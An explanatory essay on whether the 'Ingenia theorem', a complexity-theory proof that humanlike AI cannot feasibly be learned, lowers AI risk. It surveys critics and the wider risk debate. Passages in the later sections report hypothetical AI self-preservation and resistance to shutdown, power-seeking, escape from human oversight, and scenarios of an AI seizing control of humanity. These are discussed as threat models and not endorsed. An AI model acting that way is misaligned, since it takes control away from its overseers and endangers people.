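# Do proofs that humanlike AI cannot be learned reduce the risk from AI?

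## What does the proof say about learning to behave like a human?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that could do more or less any task a person can. Most companies that hope to build one rely on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to large amounts of data, much of it text that people wrote, instead of following rules written by engineers. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) challenges the hope of building AGI this way, using computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem demands. It presents a proof, called the Ingenia theorem, that no method can learn humanlike behaviour from data in a realistic amount of time.

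Such a result, even if sound, would not by itself show that AI is less dangerous, since a machine might do great harm without resembling a person. Much depends on exactly what the theorem covers, and explaining that requires a few ideas from complexity theory.

### Hard problems and learning from samples

Computer scientists use "problem" for a whole family of questions, such as sorting, and "instance" for a single case, such as one particular list of names to sort. They measure how the running time grows with the size of the instance, n. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps stays below n^c for some fixed c. Sorting is tractable because even a clumsy method needs fewer than n² comparisons, so 100 names take fewer than 10,000. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle but no polynomial-time method exists. An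 example is opening a lock that has n on-off switches and gives no clue until every switch is right. With 100 switches there are about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, and a machine that tried a billion a second could need about 40 trillion years.

For many practical problems, nobody has found a fast method or proved that none exists. The classic example is satisfiability, or SAT, in which you are given a formula that joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not", and must find truth values that make the whole formula true. Finding these values can be very slow, but checking a proposed answer is quick. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Most researchers take NP-hard problems to be intractable. This is worst-case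 hardness, which means that some instances are difficult even though many SAT formulas are easy.

Theorists show that one problem is at least as hard as another by using a reduction, a method for turning a solver for the first into a solver for the second. For example, because ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2, anyone who can square numbers quickly can also multiply them quickly, so squaring cannot be much easier than multiplying.

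Learning from samples means working out a general rule from examples. A spam filter, for instance, uses a thousand emails labelled "spam" or "not spam" to learn how to sort new ones. The examples come from a distribution, which is how likely each possible example is to turn up. For a fair die, each face has a one in six chance. For human behaviour, each example pairs a situation with a behaviour. The situation "a stranger says good morning" turns up often with "say good morning back" and hardly ever with "recite the alphabet".

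### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build humanlike AI by machine learning and has better conditions than any real engineer. She can repeatedly sample pairs, each a situation and a behaviour, from the true distribution of what people do. Her data contain no errors, irrelevant detail or sampling bias. She may use any method, including ones not yet invented, and she is guaranteed that the program she is looking for exists.

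That guarantee comes from computationalism, the view that human cognition is a form of computation. If it is, then at least one algorithm produces human behaviour, the one people run, and there may be many others that come close enough. The paper accepts all of this. Its argument is about how hard it is to find the right program by learning, which makes it different from the old argument that a machine could never think.

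They also assume that every candidate program runs fast, so any difficulty must lie in finding the AI, not in running it. They require only that Dr. Ingenia's programming language be rich enough to express simple devices such as feedforward neural networks (layers of units that pass signals in one direction). These generous assumptions are meant to give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They reason that if the task is infeasible with perfect data, it can only be harder with the data real engineers use, which is text from the internet, often with no record of who produced it or what situation prompted it.

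The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, runs as follows. Given an integer K and a way of sampling from a distribution 𝒟, find a program L_A, of length at most K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where the situation s comes from 𝒟. The symbols are less forbidding with a toy case beside them, whose numbers are purely illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Toy case |
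|---|---|---|
| s | a situation, written as a string of zeros and ones | a scrap of text |
| n | the maximum length of a situation, in bits | 100 bits, about twelve characters |
| B, and its size \|B\| | the set of all possible behaviours, and how many there are | 8 possible replies |
| B_s, and its size \|B_s\| | the behaviours that humans might show in situation s, and how many there are | 2 of the 8 replies |
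| 𝒟 | the distribution of situation-behaviour pairs | how often each scrap turns up with each reply |
| A, and A(s) | the algorithm, and what it does in situation s | a chatbot, and its reply |
| L_A | the program that describes A | the chatbot's code |
| K | the maximum length of that program | the memory Dr. Ingenia has for storing it |
| Pr[...] | the probability of the event in brackets when s comes from 𝒟 | the share of scraps that get a humanlike reply |
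| ε(n) | the margin by which A must beat chance | 1/n², or 0.0001 |
| δ(n) | the probability with which the learning itself must succeed | 1/n, or 0.01 |

The two Greek letters determine how demanding the requirement is. Both stand for arbitrary "non-negligible" functions, and a function f is non-negligible if there is a fixed d such that f(n) ≥ 1/n^d once n is large enough. Both 1/n² and 1/n^50 qualify, but 1/2^n does not, because it shrinks faster than any such fraction.

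The proof sets a very low standard for learning. In the toy case, a program that picks its reply at random is humanlike 2 times in 8, or 25% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to be humanlike 25.01% of the time. Over 10,000 situations, that means 2,501 humanlike replies instead of about 2,500. Since δ(n) is 0.01, she can also fail to produce such a program in 99 of 100 training attempts.

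The standard measures agreement with behaviour that people might show, not skill. A chess program that always found the best move would earn no credit in positions where no human would play that move.

According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method, present or future, can meet even this standard in time that grows only polynomially with the complexity of the situations. The task may well be feasible for trivially simple situations, where n is small. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that at the complexity of real human situations it would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

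### How the proof works

The proof is by contradiction and uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is described in the paper itself as "somewhat unnatural" and has no particular connection to human minds. The input is a size limit k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The task is to determine which of two cases holds, when one of them is guaranteed to hold. Either an efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of size at most k predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)). (This δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the δ(n) above. With n at 10,000 and δ at one half, the advantage over a coin toss is 1 in 2^100.)

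Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that a short program can predict perfectly from data that no short program can predict much better than a coin toss.

Now suppose that a fast learner for AI-by-Learning existed. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by giving it that problem's samples in place of human data, with K set equal to k. Each x would be a situation and each y the one appropriate behaviour out of two, so chance would be one half. The learner may succeed only rarely, so we would run it many times. At a success rate of 1 in 100, for example, 500 independent runs leave less than a 1% chance that all of them fail. We would then test every program it returned on fresh samples and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, the best one returned will almost certainly beat chance by a detectable margin.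 If none exists, no program within the size limit can beat chance by more than a tiny margin, so the best one will score about one half. The test therefore distinguishes the two cases. The number of runs and the number of test samples both stay polynomial, so the whole procedure is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance is supposed to have no fast solution, so no such learner exists.

The argument depends mainly on Hirahara's theorem, which settled a question that the complexity theorist Ker-I Ko had raised some thirty years earlier. The theorem is slightly stronger than the proof requires, because in the hopeless case even programs somewhat larger than the limit do no better than chance, however long they run. In the "perfect" case of the hard instances, y follows from x by a linear rule, which checks whether the number of ones at certain positions in x is odd or even. Hirahara notes that it is easy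 to find some rule that fits the data with Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations. Deciding whether a small program can do the same job is NP-hard, so the difficulty comes from the size limit, which is K in Dr. Ingenia's problem. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) have since strengthened a result used in the proof, on how hard it is to approximate the solution of a related minimisation problem.

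The claim that learning is intractable also depends on an unproven assumption. Hirahara's reduction from NP uses random choices, and the procedure that van Rooij and colleagues build from the imaginary learner is randomised too, with a small probability of error. A fast learner would therefore give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm that is nearly always right. This is a contradiction only if some problem in NP has no such algorithm. That assumption is written as NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that such algorithms solve. Nearly all complexity theorists believe it, but nobody has proved it. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

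### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems that appear "within the next few decades or so" are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They argue that engineers build AI systems either with fast methods or by cutting a slow method short, and that neither approach can solve an intractable problem, so the resulting systems must fall short of even the very low standard in the theorem. They call such a system a decoy because it looks humanlike under weak tests but is not.

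They add that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They hold that the errors cannot be kept small, and that present systems do not capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately. This is a much stronger claim than the quoted phrase, which could also describe a very good system. Strings of 100 bits allow about 10^30 situations, so a program that erred in one out of every million would still be wrong in about 10^24.

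This seems to conflict with the experience of talking to a chatbot, as they acknowledge. They answer that people do not test the systems hard enough. Developers tend to report that a system beats the previous best on some benchmark, and readers take this to mean that it is good. They cite work from 2023 in which apparent likeness to humans broke down under closer examination, for instance in speech recognition and in the handling of less common features of language. They expect this cycle of claim and debunking to continue for as long as the field ignores the theorem.

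The paper extends its conclusion from whole minds to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. It argues that learning any of these is also intractable, because each already has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. Building the mind piece by piece would not help. If engineers could quickly learn approximate models of every part and quickly fit the parts together, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out. At least one of the two steps must therefore be intractable.

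The concern stated throughout the paper is about science. Some psychologists had begun to treat AI systems as models of human cognition, or even as substitutes for human participants in experiments, and van Rooij and colleagues think this distorts psychology's picture of its subject. They want AI to return to supplying concepts and formal tools for theories of the mind. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) disputes the proof, arguing that it depends on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data.

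## How has the proof been used against claims about AGI and against fears of AI?

People draw three conclusions from impossibility results about AI: that AGI is not inevitable, that machine learning will never produce it, and that we therefore have less reason to fear AI. These conclusions differ a lot in strength. Someone can deny that AGI is inevitable and still think it likely, or be sure that machine learning will never produce AGI and still fear what it produces instead. Van Rooij and colleagues draw the first two conclusions but not the third. Others do draw the third, but their reasons have little to do with the Ingenia theorem.

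### "Inevitable"

In their 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues mainly argue against the claim that present methods will inevitably produce AGI within the foreseeable future. They complain that some AI companies describe AGI as something they are about to create "whether we want to or not". The paper treats building humanlike AI as a search through a space of possible programs. Anyone who says this search is bound to succeed in practice, they argue, is claiming at least to have a procedure that finds the right program, if there is one, in a realistic amount of time. That person must therefore prove both that such a fast procedure can exist and that they have it. If the Ingenia theorem is right, no such procedure exists, so nobody can prove that one does.

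This is a very high standard for the word "inevitable". Nobody has offered either proof, so the inevitability claim would fail the standard even if the Ingenia theorem were wrong. But the conclusion is modest, because people can predict AGI without claiming to have a proof. They may have watched AI systems improve as companies added data and computing power, and expect more of the same. Nobody in 1961 could have proved that astronauts would reach the Moon by 1970, yet a forecaster who thought it likely would have been right. Similarly, a forecaster who gives AGI a 90% chance by some date has not called it inevitable, so the demand for a proof does not apply to that forecast.

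To refute the forecast, van Rooij and colleagues need the stronger claim that machine learning will not produce humanlike AI at all. That claim depends on the whole theorem, including its assumption about the data distribution, which Guerzhoy disputes.

### "Impossible"

The stronger claim in the 2024 paper covered only the next few decades, but public statements of the result have been less careful about that limit. When the paper appeared in September 2024, Radboud University in the Netherlands, where van Rooij and Guest work, used the word "impossible" in its announcement and gave a lack of computing power as the reason. In a short article for psychologists, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026), they write that if engineers rely on machine learning, "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". In Radboud's press release for that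 article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij said that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" and that companies could spend astronomical resources and still not get close.

The theorem gives no timescale. To turn a result about how the required computation grows into a number of years, we need to know how big the instances are and how steeply the computation needed by the best method rises. We know both for the lock with 100 switches, but for human behaviour they are guesses. The comparison with the sun may fairly describe what the authors expect, but they have not proved it.

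A second change in the wording, which is easier to miss, is the phrase "human-level cognition". The theorem concerns likeness to people, not skill, but most readers of a press release will take the phrase to mean ability. Van Rooij and colleagues encourage this reading by writing "human(-like or -level)" throughout their paper, as if one proof covered both. A reader could easily conclude that they had proved a limit on how capable machines can become.

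Van Rooij and Guest have become more cautious in one respect. In the preprint of *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they called AI systems decoys that "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". In the published version, they changed the wording to "cannot realistically approximate" and "reliable domain-general way". The second change restricts the claim to performance across an open-ended range of subjects. They also stated in the preprint that machine learning would not yield any tractable account of capacities such as reasoning and planning. In the published version, they write only that there is no good reason to expect one.

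A footnote in the preprint goes further and includes the concession that AI systems "may predict or mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks". This fits the 2024 paper, which distinguishes domain-specific AI, such as a program that can play chess but not do the dishes, from domain-general AI. The footnote matters more than the remark about the sun to anyone worried about danger, because a well-circumscribed task can be harmful.

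### What the authors say about danger

The 2024 paper contains no argument about catastrophic risk. Van Rooij and colleagues write that "many societal problems surrounding AI have received thorough treatment elsewhere" and limit their discussion to cognitive science.

They certainly think AI causes harm. In the same paper they write that companies can replace workers with AI only by relying on a growing number of hidden workers, whom they pay and treat poorly. They also say that "AI" can mean an ideology in which replacing people with machines is desirable. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest added that AI harms the environment and amplifies discrimination. They also warned that psychologists who automate their theorising will lose skills and may give false credibility to pseudoscience. None of these harms requires AGI, because they come from existing systems or the industry that makes them. Anyone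 who cites the theorem as a reason to worry less about AI is therefore drawing a conclusion that the people who proved it did not draw.

### "Relax"

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, openly argue that we need not fear AI because it cannot match human intelligence. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) still hold that an AI equal to or better than human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". In a 2022 text for *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, a feature on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA, they replied "Relax. Machines will not rule the world" to a claim they attribute to Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that AI could become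 an immortal dictator.

University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) gives two reasons for calm. One is that without AGI there can be no Singularity, the supposed point at which AI becomes uncontrollable and the change irreversible. The other is that there cannot be a "machine will", since every AI application rests on the intentions of human beings. The second argument is separate from the first and hardly depends on the mathematics, because if machines have no will of their own, even a very able one would not seize power on its own account. But the people whose intentions direct the machine may still have bad ones. Smith also grants that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings completely governed by rules.

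The mathematical argument is the main one. The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, took it apart in a long reply to the first edition. As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI is the application of mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
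3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
4. Mathematics cannot model a complex system well enough to predict what it will do.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine whose intelligence equals or exceeds ours, and AGI is impossible.
6. So the Singularity is impossible too.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" as a technical term for a system in which averages over time and space lose important information and the next state depends on more than the last step or two. They count turbulence, the swirling of a fluid, among the simplest examples. They argue that human language and thought are also complex systems, and that no model fitted to a complex system's past behaviour will reliably predict its future behaviour.

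None of this is learning theory, and it starts from quite different assumptions about people.

| | Ingenia theorem | Complex-systems argument |
|---|---|---|
| Is human thinking a computation? | Yes, for the sake of argument | No |
| Is there a distribution of human behaviour to learn from? | Yes, and the engineer can sample it without error | No |
| What is the obstacle? | Finding the right program takes too long | No adequate mathematical model exists |
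| Could new mathematics help? | No, if the proof is sound and NP ⊄ BPP | Only a revolution greater than the invention of calculus |

The row about the distribution shows the difference best. Landgrebe and Smith write of language that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". The two arguments do not conflict, because van Rooij and colleagues give Dr. Ingenia a distribution to sample from only to make her task easier. But neither argument supports the other, and the Ingenia theorem, for example, gives no reason to believe that the brain cannot be modelled mathematically.

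### Rapaport's reply

Much of Rapaport's reply is about what "AGI" means. He reads Landgrebe and Smith as wanting a near-perfect emulation of human intelligence, since they write that for an AGI acting in natural environments "inexact predictions are insufficient". He asks whether humans always make exact predictions in such environments, which they do not. In his example, Landgrebe and Smith demand from self-driving cars the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but people are not perfect drivers either. He suggests judging the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some of their accidents are of a new kind.

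Rapaport also separates simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it turns the same inputs into the same outputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same inner steps. He thinks that simulation is enough for AGI, and that an AGI need not match any particular person, only fall within the range of human ability.

Rapaport also disputes the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith say they mean it in the strict mathematical sense, and their model is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof and show at most that no currently known method can model complex systems. To rule out future methods, they cite the opinions of great physicists and the size of the mathematical revolution required, but Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer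 ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

Landgrebe and Smith write that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this to suggest that complete modelling may be intractable, but answers that some complex systems might still be possible to model, just as people solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem. That problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and is NP-hard in general. A proof of worst-case hardness does not rule out solving some cases, and this limit applies to the Ingenia theorem as well.

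Rapaport's complaint about perfection does not apply to the proof, because AI-by-Learning asks only for a program slightly better than chance. The distinction between copying people and doing what they can do may apply, however. Rapaport quotes a remark by the psychologist Keith Holyoak that cognitive scientists want humanlike models, whereas pure AI researchers "just want to get the job done". If that is right, a proof about humanlike behaviour may not cover what those researchers are trying to build. The advice to "relax" would also lose most of its mathematical support, since a machine could reach the range of human ability without emulating anybody's brain. Rapaport draws no alarming conclusion from this, and writes that he has "no brief for the Singularity".

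### The distraction argument

Other critics discourage talk of catastrophic AI without claiming that catastrophe is impossible. They say the talk itself does harm by feeding the hype around AI and drawing attention away from what AI is doing to people now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of this complaint from the press and blogs, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and restates it as premises and a conclusion.

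The first premise is that talk about existential risk, here meaning mainly the risk of human extinction, has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves, allows companies to frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion is that talk about existential risk distracts from those harms.

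Swoboda and colleagues question both premises. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused funding for generative AI to grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that rapid development then made people worry. They add that warnings about AI need not portray it as all-powerful. Some researchers, for example, warn that existing language models and biological design tools could help someone make a biological weapon. Many executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society who do not share the executives' interests. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme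 risks from AI, so the paper does not come from a neutral source.

Their answer is persuasive about money but less so about attention, because budgets can grow but a parliament's time is limited. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, writes that in his experience of policy meetings, the people with the power to regulate have far less time than the people advising them. In his account, those who expect AGI shaped the vocabulary of these meetings, and anyone who questions it risks seeming unhelpful. He adds that calling systems deceptive or scheming reinforces the companies' own picture of a powerful product. He offers testimony rather than measurements, but he describes how talk of risk could crowd out other subjects without any change in investment.

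The distraction argument is about the effects of a warning, and a warning can have bad effects and still be true. Showing that the danger is small takes a separate argument, which an impossibility proof could provide. If the proof showed that catastrophic AI is impossible, any time a parliament spent on it would be wasted, and the critics would be right about priorities without having to prove anything about hype. If it does not show this, the question is how to divide attention between two kinds of harm that may both be real.

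### Slowing down something that is not inevitable

The claim that AGI is not inevitable can support people who want to stop AI development just as well as people who want to build AI in peace. If AGI were inevitable, trying to prevent it would be pointless, so a campaigner who wants governments to halt its development has to believe that they could. People who deny inevitability can thus want AI to slow down for opposite reasons, either because they think the companies might succeed, with terrible results, or because they think the companies will fail and the failure will be expensive.

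Van Rooij and Guest are among those who expect the pursuit of AGI to fail. They write in the 2026 article that it will meanwhile pollute the planet and exploit underpaid labour, and they advise their own field to work slowly and not automate science. The 2024 paper cites van Rooij's blog post *Stop feeding the hype and start resisting*. Landgrebe and Smith, writing in the Blog of the APA, also think that much of the money going into AI may be "down the drain", although they draw the comforting conclusion as well.

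Salvaggio, writing in October 2025, shows that one can doubt AGI altogether and still want safety policy. He finds the evidence for a path to superintelligence flimsy and regards false faith in brittle systems as the greatest risk from AI, but he also writes that measures taken in advance "help prevent needless catastrophes". He draws a comparison with the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design outpaced its safety and whose troubles led to important changes in how manufacturers build cars. Someone who rates the technology more highly than he does could accept the same comparison.

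### The inference in full

The thought that the proof should calm us can now be written out as an argument:

1. Dangerous AI must be humanlike.
2. Humanlike AI cannot feasibly come from learning.
3. So dangerous AI will not come from learning.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Van Rooij and colleagues supply the second premise but do not assert the first. Landgrebe and Smith defend a similar argument in full, replacing "humanlike" with "as intelligent as a human" and learning with mathematical modelling.

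The argument also works only if "humanlike" means the same thing in both premises. In the theorem it describes behaviour, so the first premise would be that a machine must behave like us to do us great harm, which is far from obvious. If "humanlike" means "as capable as a human", the first premise sounds more plausible, but the Ingenia theorem no longer establishes the second.

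## Does an AI system have to be humanlike to be dangerous?

Even if the Ingenia theorem is sound and nobody will ever train a machine to behave like a person, this makes AI safer only to the extent that dangerous systems have to be humanlike, and some do not. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues, who used an AI system meant for inventing medicines. The system worked with molecules and could not hold a conversation, but they showed that it could easily generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than known weapons.

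Taken literally, then, the premise that dangerous AI must be humanlike is false. But someone reassured by the proof could still argue that only a humanlike machine could do the worst things, such as wiping out humanity or taking permanent control of it, and this narrower premise is much harder to dismiss.

### How people who worry about AI define what they fear

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as, roughly, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

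Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that give a limited total reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in E, with simpler environments counting for more.

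Suppose there are only two environments, with K values of 3 and 5, which give them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple one and 0.5 in the complex one scores 0.1125 + 0.0156, or about 0.128. An agent that earns 0.8 in both scores 0.125, making it slightly less intelligent by this measure. How the agents earned their rewards doesn't affect their scores. Winning chess moves that no human would play get full credit here, although they earn no credit in AI-by-Learning. Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment, but it still shows that one can define general intelligence without mentioning people.

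Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people misjudge AI when they expect it to think like a human. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he recalls old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had assumed, without noticing, that an alien would find human women attractive. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place. On this view, an AI's differences from us are a reason for alarm, because our instincts about other minds come from dealing with humans. MIRI is now among the most alarmed groups in the debate, and its report *The Problem* calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development.

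The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis implies that such a machine is possible, but doesn't by itself give a reason to expect one. Bostrom also argues that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of self-preservation, since an AI that no longer exists cannot achieve anything. A machine might therefore resist being switched off without feeling anything like a human fear of death.

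Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) focuses on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, using a model of the world. And their model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain by having power over people and their surroundings. A system could have all three properties without behaving as a human would, but it would need to know something about humans to have the third, or to be good at persuasion.

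AI companies also define danger by what a model can do. These examples come from the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks, which they revise often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help to novices in making known biological or chemical threats. One way to reach the cybersecurity threshold was to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar threshold for weapons and another for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered comparable risks and added harmful manipulation, as well as reasoning that could help a model escape human oversight.

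These thresholds mostly use human performance as a measure of what a system can do. A model that did a junior researcher's job would cross Anthropic's threshold even if it used methods no researcher would use. The manipulation threshold is different, because a system that changes people's beliefs must in some sense have learned how people respond.

Other definitions follow the same pattern. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes the worry to be about goal-directed systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". An article in *Nature*, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, defines general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. *The Illusion of AGI* objects that this leaves out what matters about intelligence, an inner state that makes discernment possible.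 That may be a good objection if we want to know whether a machine thinks, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the machine could help someone make a weapon.

### What safety researchers have said in reply

Searches of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, three websites that host much of the debate about AI safety, found no direct reply to van Rooij and colleagues, though the searches were not exhaustive. Guerzhoy does reply directly, but he disputes the proof, not its bearing on risk. A reply on risk has to come from what safety researchers and others have written about complexity theory or danger in general.

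The closest argument is in *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post from 2023 or earlier, which opens by claiming that complexity theory is of no practical use for working out the limits of AI. The post argues that even when a problem is NP-hard, an AI may be able to exploit some regularity in the instance it faces, settle for an approximate answer, or avoid the problem altogether.

This last possibility matters most for danger. In the discussion under the post, one commenter concedes that some codes may be unbreakable even for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but asks what good an unbreakable key to your bitcoin wallet would do if the machine could take you and your computer apart. The commenter also cites engines and computer chips. Engineers design modern chips all the time, although anyone who tried to do so by testing every possible layout would never finish.

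The comparison shows that there can be an easy way to avoid a hard search, but not that there always is, as the post's readers complained. One argued that errors from approximate answers accumulate over a long plan, and that nobody can reliably compute how people will react to it. Another pointed out that in the frightening stories the AI usually succeeds at the first attempt. The reply was that an AI may not need to if it can learn from a few failures more quickly than people can. This is reasonable, but a failed attempt to seize power might also alert people, who would then make the next attempt harder.

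In the EA Forum discussion of *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a sceptic about AGI holds that current AI is not building models capable of the full range of human thought, including planning and creativity. The sceptic calls this question "to a large extent orthogonal" to when AI systems will be capable of destroying us, and adds that they already are. Even if that last claim is wrong, the two questions can have different answers.

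Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who is worried about AI, also separates the question of whether it is dangerous from whether it is humanlike. In an essay on why experts disagree so strongly about extinction, he assumes that someone has built machines that outperform people in most domains, and says it does not matter whether they are language models or something else. He is concerned about the power that such machines would provide, whoever uses it. He thinks many people reject the idea of extinction risk because they find it implausible that a machine would turn against its makers, even though that is only one way things could go wrong.

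Most of Nielsen's argument depends on a large assumption, and someone who believes the theorem also rules out machines with such abilities will not accept it. The part that doesn't depend on it concerns weaker systems that make dangerous technologies easier to produce.

### The case that the worst dangers need humanlike thought

The best argument for the narrower premise is that controlling humanity permanently, unlike doing it one terrible injury, would mean overcoming continual resistance. People would strike, sabotage, lie about what they were doing, and invent tactics that had never appeared in any data. They would also look for situations the machine could not handle, and if it could deal only with familiar kinds of situations, it would sooner or later meet one.

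Van Rooij and colleagues think this open-endedness makes human thought hard to reproduce. In their example, a person can play a game of chess, work out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and years later use the incident in a novel. A machine that ruled people would constantly need such insight, for instance to guess why a general had stopped answering messages. Van Rooij and colleagues include planning, decision-making and communication among the capacities that nobody knows how to realise in a computer, and their conclusion applies to these single capacities as well as to whole minds.

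The theorem supports one part of this argument. If a machine could predict, for any situation, something a human might do in it, we could make the machine humanlike by having it do whatever it predicted. So if no fast method can learn to behave like people even slightly better than chance, no fast method can learn to predict them that well across all situations either. An AI that learned from data and tried to rule humanity would therefore lack a general ability to predict what people do.

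Some of the writers most worried about AI unintentionally support the view that an AI system has to be humanlike to be dangerous. *10 quick takes about AGI* treats abstract reasoning as something that emerges from any sufficiently hard and general problem. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further and argues that an AGI's ability to deceive and plot is in some sense "the same" capability as its ability to engineer nanotechnology, so you can no more remove the first and keep the second than build an AGI that drives red cars but not blue ones. The post presents this as bad news because it means that no one can make an AGI safe by deleting its dangerous skills. But if the skills do come as a single package that includes open-ended human thought, a proof that the package cannot be learned would rule out all of them.

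In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a separate argument based on AI's physical dependence on people, who supply its energy, chips and raw materials. To do without us, an AI would first need mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories that ran without human help. Writing soon after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, they thought robotics was progressing far too slowly for this to happen in the foreseeable future. They expected each step towards a fully automated economy to give people a chance to intervene. In the meantime, they argue, a superintelligence would see that it needs us as we need the plants that make our oxygen, and would try to keep us alive.

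Many researchers also doubt that present methods can produce the necessary abilities. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* lists the weaknesses behind these doubts, including weaknesses in long-term planning, causal reasoning, continual learning and dealing with the physical world. These weaknesses were observed in particular systems, and later systems may overcome them, whereas van Rooij and colleagues claim a barrier that no later system could overcome. The two arguments are stronger together, since the theorem would explain why the weaknesses persist.

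### Answers to that case

The theorem concerns humanlike behavior. The argument conflates this with competence across many kinds of task and with understanding humans well enough to influence them, but a system could have some of these without the others.

An AI system might be generally competent without behaving like a human, as Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence allows. It could handle strikes, sabotage and broken supply lines with strategies that no human ruler would think of, and still score badly on human likeness. Whether anyone could train such a system is a question for learning theory. If the proof about human behaviour also covers general competence, this argument fails. Otherwise, the opposing argument loses its mathematical support and has to rely on the weaknesses of particular systems.

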